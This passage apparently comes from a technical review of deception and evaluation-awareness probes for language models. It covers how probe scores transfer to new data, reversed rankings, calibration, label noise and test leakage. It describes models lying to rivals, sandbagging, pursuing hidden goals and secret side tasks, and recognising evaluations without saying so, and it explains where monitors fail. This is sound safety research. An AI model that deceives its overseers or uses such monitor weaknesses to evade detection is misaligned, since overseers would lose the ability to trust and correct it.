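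Activations can improve detection even when the resulting alarm isn't good enough to use alone. In Gao's tests at the 5% limit, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the TPR from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. Adding them brought no gain for planted instructions.

Probes also need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their selected probe at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running a language-model classifier. When they passed the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

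A second check can make even the alarm from the start of this section useful. That probe flags 10,094 of a million transcripts, and 95 of those are deceptive. If a slower classifier then detects 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, about 186 alarms remain and 46% of them are real. This calculation assumes that the classifier is no more likely to flag an honest transcript because the probe flagged it. If both monitors reacted to the same misleading words, many more false alarms would remain.

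## Do scores hold up on new data and with doubtful labels?

A probe's score measures how well its outputs match one set of labels on one collection of texts. On other texts, the probe may rank cases less accurately or even in reverse, and its probabilities may no longer match the actual frequencies. Errors in the labels usually make a good probe look worse than it is, and sometimes make a bad one look good.

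### Ranking on other datasets

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An August 2026 replication reproduced these values from the published scores, then fitted similar probes to five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The data came from three of the original tests: role-plays, simulated insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

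The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. In 30 tests on the other datasets, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. All five probes trained on role-plays ranked sandbagging cases backwards, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged only about 0.52, so these reversals explain only part of the failure.

Part of the reason may be that the role-plays are free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of at least 0.99 even with the smallest model, which suggests that the multiple-choice format contains an easy cue. The replication also ran the small models on text written by the 70B model, so it doesn't show that the original probes transfer badly.

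Training probes on more varied data can fix some failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, probes for the 4B and 27B models had mean AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Kumar therefore blames the original failure on narrow training data rather than an inherent weakness of probes. Transfer between subject areas was a separate problem, which Kumar attributes to differences in how the model represents deception in each area.

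In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured the effects of several changes separately. Their probes predicted whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question was correct. They had the questions rewritten as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages, and trained the main probe on the textbook version. That probe's mean AUROC on new textbook-style questions was 0.775 across four models.

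| Change from the training data | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of the training questions barely changed the AUROC (0.559 against 0.561), so question format wasn't the cause of the low scores. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

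The comparison slightly favours writing style, because the researchers used each style's test results to choose its best layer but kept a fixed layer for the other exams. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops for style between 0.08 and 0.16, so it's unclear whether a new style is easier for the probe than MMLU-medical. MedMCQA is clearly harder than either.

### When the ranking is reversed

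An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes but ranks them the wrong way round.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found such a reversal in a probe for evaluation awareness. They built the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or being evaluated. They then tested whether the direction separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In the middle layers of one model, Nemotron3-49B, the score averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on mathematics problems and factual questions also gave reversed results on MASK.

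Heidari and colleagues say that this separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. An operator can't use such a probe on new data without labelled examples to show which sign is correct. Choosing the sign after seeing the test results also inflates AUROC, because even a useless probe then scores at least 0.5.

A reversed score doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. One probe was trained to predict the true value using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true value is always the answer the game requires, so the probe could have learned to predict either.

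With rivals, the true value and the required answer are always opposites. The same scores therefore satisfy

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 against the truth and therefore 0.994 against the required answer. Training the probe on both kinds of conversation raised its AUROC against the truth to 1.000. However, this probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the value, so the result shows only that the value was still readable.

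Fitting a new probe for each condition can itself create differences in scores between conditions. When the researcher refitted a truth probe for each of 14 prompts given to the same Llama model, AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfectly accurate with allies. The refitted scores could easily have led someone to conclude that certain prompts make the model hide what it knows.

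von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar confusion between truth and obedience in published probes. They collected true answers from models in their normal assistant role and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone gave away the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it.

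These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
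| True and false statements, some with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four existing probes in the table ranked obedient false answers above disobedient true ones in the formatting test. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row, avoids this because its training data includes cases where obeying means stating a falsehood. They designed it with these tests in mind, so its perfect score in the last column is expected, but it also did best with the character prompts.

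A probe that passes the known tests may still respond to something other than its target. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Calibration on new data

A probe can keep most of its ranking on new data and still give badly wrong probabilities. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. They translated 3,000 English problems into nine other languages and sampled five answers to each version. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the nine languages:

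| Probe's training language | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| All ten, with the same total number of examples | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| The language of the test | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

The English probe's AUROC was only 0.029 lower than that of probes trained in the test language, but its ECE was four times as high. The model solved 71.6% of problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, and the same probe output corresponded to different success rates in different languages.

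Paganelli and colleagues tried to correct the English probe with Platt scaling, fitting one curve to data from all ten languages. This lowered ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099. A single curve can't fix errors that differ between languages, because lowering an output that is too high in Swahili also lowers the same output in languages where it was already right. A separate curve for each language might work better, but would need labelled examples in every language.

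The medical probes' probabilities were poorly calibrated even without a change of style. Mean ECE was 0.341 across the four models and four styles, and no combination had an ECE below 0.19, including those with textbook prose. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each combination, reduced the mean to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues point out that all but one combination stayed above 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But each test had only about 100 cases, and with so few, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.10, so much of the remaining error may not be real miscalibration.

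Thresholds were just as unstable. For one model, the threshold that maximized TPR minus FPR was 0.04 for one writing style and 1.00 for another. As with the jailbreak detectors, a threshold chosen on one kind of text could be useless on another.

Comparing AUROC on the old and new data helps show which repair is possible. If AUROC has barely changed within each group of similar texts, refitting the scale or threshold for each group may be enough. If AUROC has fallen close to 0.5, as it did on MedMCQA, refitting can make the outputs reflect how poorly the probe separates the classes, but it can't restore the ranking. The probe then needs different training data, and perhaps another layer or design. Refitting and retraining both require labels from the new data, which are especially hard to get for deception.

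### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers have to know the model's beliefs and goals, and a false answer alone doesn't show these.

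For example, a model might have learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It may be responding only to the name, with no aim of changing what Alice believes. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts its answers to what the user knows.

Role-play also makes some labels doubtful. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely denied the breach, but wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rules, the reply is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real, and a novelist doesn't deceive readers by writing a character who lies.

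A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to talk out of that identity, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. By contrast, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always ended the roles in MASK. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model still holds a belief that it expressed in a different conversation.

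Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of this doubt when the model states an intention to deceive. But deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning would be labelled honest. A probe that only recognised talk of deception would also do well on such a test.

*Telling FIBS* uses a narrower target, statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Most of its examples contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool call, which makes the labels much easier to check. However, the narrower target leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues warn that role-play and changed beliefs make knowing falsehoods hard to label too.

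Whether a probe appears to work can depend on the definition of a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal assistant role, even if it fits the character the model is playing. By that definition, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.328 when both answers followed the character's prompt. If a lie instead meant contradicting the character's beliefs, every label would be reversed and the AUROC would be 0.672.

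Evaluation awareness is also hard to label. Asking a model whether it was being evaluated changes the situation, and counting unprompted mentions misses cases where the model recognises an evaluation without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

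Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt by training a model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The best of ten linear probes predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.661 on four benchmarks. The symbol is an imperfect label too, because on one benchmark for agents the model used it in only 6.3% of its answers even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated.

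Language-model judges can also disagree badly. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same texts under two sets of instructions. For some models, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 57% to 67% of texts under the looser instructions, but in only 3% to 6% under the other set. With the looser instructions, it often gave high scores to reasoning that discussed an assigned role but did not mention a test.

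For Qwen3-8B, the two versions agreed on 92.3% of texts, but this is less impressive than it sounds. One flagged 3.1% of texts and the other 5.4%, so they would have agreed on 91.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved:

κ = (0.923 − 0.918) / (1 − 0.918) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. No model in the comparison had a kappa above 0.09.

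### What wrong labels do to a score

A small share of wrong labels can greatly distort a score when the property is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and an annotator gets 1% of the labels wrong at random. The annotator then labels one deceptive transcript as honest and 99 honest ones as deceptive, so half of the 198 transcripts labelled deceptive are honest.

A perfect detector scores all 100 deceptive transcripts high and the others low. Measured against these labels, it appears to miss half of the positives. Its AUROC is 0.75, because half of the transcripts labelled deceptive outrank nearly all the others and the rest tie with them. More generally, if the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class,

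measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here α is the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and β is the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. In the example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.0001. On a balanced test set with the same 1% error rate, both would be 0.01, and a perfect detector would score 0.99.

*Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its training dataset are wrong. That dataset is balanced, so random errors at this rate would limit a perfect detector's AUROC to about 0.993. If only 1% of examples were positive, the same error rate would limit it to about 0.79. The estimate comes from comparing the dataset's labels with labels from another language model, Claude Fable 5, so it misses any errors the two sets share.

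When the property is rare, the easiest way to reduce label errors is to recheck the examples labelled positive. In the example, fixing any wrong labels among the 198 transcripts labelled deceptive would remove all but one of the 100 errors and raise the perfect detector's measured AUROC above 0.999.

Proper scores have a related problem. According to Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, they favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth when observations contain errors. For a probe, the observation is the label. If labels flip with probability ε and the true probability is p, the label is positive with probability

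ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This output therefore has the best expected score. If ε is 0.01, the probe should output 0.01 for a transcript that is certainly honest and 0.99 for one that is certainly deceptive.

Log loss can heavily penalize a better detector when some labels are wrong. Suppose a perfect detector outputs 0.00001 for honest transcripts and 0.99999 for deceptive ones. On the noisy labels, its log loss is 0.115 nats, almost all of it from the 100 wrong labels. A probe that always outputs 0.02 has a lower log loss, 0.097, so it appears better even though it can't distinguish any two transcripts.

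Ferro defines corrected scores that remove this bias. For labels that flip with a known probability ε, one such correction replaces S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) with

S*(q, 1) = [(1 − ε)S(q, 1) − εS(q, 0)] / (1 − 2ε)

S*(q, 0) = [(1 − ε)S(q, 0) − εS(q, 1)] / (1 − 2ε)

Each transcript's corrected score, averaged over random errors in the labels, equals the score it would have had with its true label. For example, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector that outputs 0 and 1 has an ordinary Brier score of 0.01. After the correction, each correct label contributes −0.0102 and each wrong one 1.0102, so the average is 0, which is the detector's score on the true labels.

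The correction needs a good estimate of ε. If the researchers assumed an error rate of 0.5% when it was really 1%, the perfect detector's corrected score would be 0.005 instead of 0. The formula also assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. If a judge tends to label role-plays as deceptive, a probe that only detects role-play can match the judge's labels better than a true lie detector would, and the formula won't correct for this.

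### Test data that gives the answer away

Even when the labels are correct, a probe can score well by predicting them from something irrelevant. A 2026 audit examined a probe for whether a model knows it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompt, but changed little when the auditor removed a random piece of text of the same length. The auditor concluded that the probe was detecting the tag instead of the model's awareness.

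The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tag was also the model's only evidence that it was being monitored. Without the tag, even a probe that measured awareness perfectly would score 0.50. A more informative test would be to give the model the same information in different words and check whether the probe still works.

In the test by Donnelly and colleagues, the leak was in the first word of the prompts from one benchmark, BBH. Those prompts all began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the § symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, which alone would have made it look like an excellent detector of evaluation awareness, but its AUROC was only 0.443 to 0.494 on the other three benchmarks.

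Researchers can prevent some leaks when they build a test. *AgentDecept* hid the expected honest and deceptive outcomes from the judging model, along with records of how the agent had been put under pressure. This makes it harder for the judge to copy the intended label instead of checking what the agent did. *Telling FIBS* uses equal numbers of true and false cases and controls for length and number of messages, so a probe can't succeed by learning that lies tend to be longer.

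*Telling FIBS* also reduces the effect of the surrounding text on the probe's scores. It adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", runs the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracts one score from the other. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out.

A leak may remain in the paper's tests on agents with secret side tasks. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. But the researchers had told the agents to carry out the side tasks, and the probe could draw on that instruction, while the monitors could not see the agents' system prompts. Steps taken before the agent began its side task count as negative cases, which limits how much a probe can gain by detecting the instruction alone. It could still gain something, because honest runs, which had no such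 instruction, are also negative cases.

In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell these apart, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. With a threshold set on the probe's usual kind of data, it detected 94% of the lies with an FPR of 3%. The probe might be detecting that the goal is familiar to the model rather than that the model is lying. Testing it on the same model's truthful admissions of that goal would help distinguish the two explanations.
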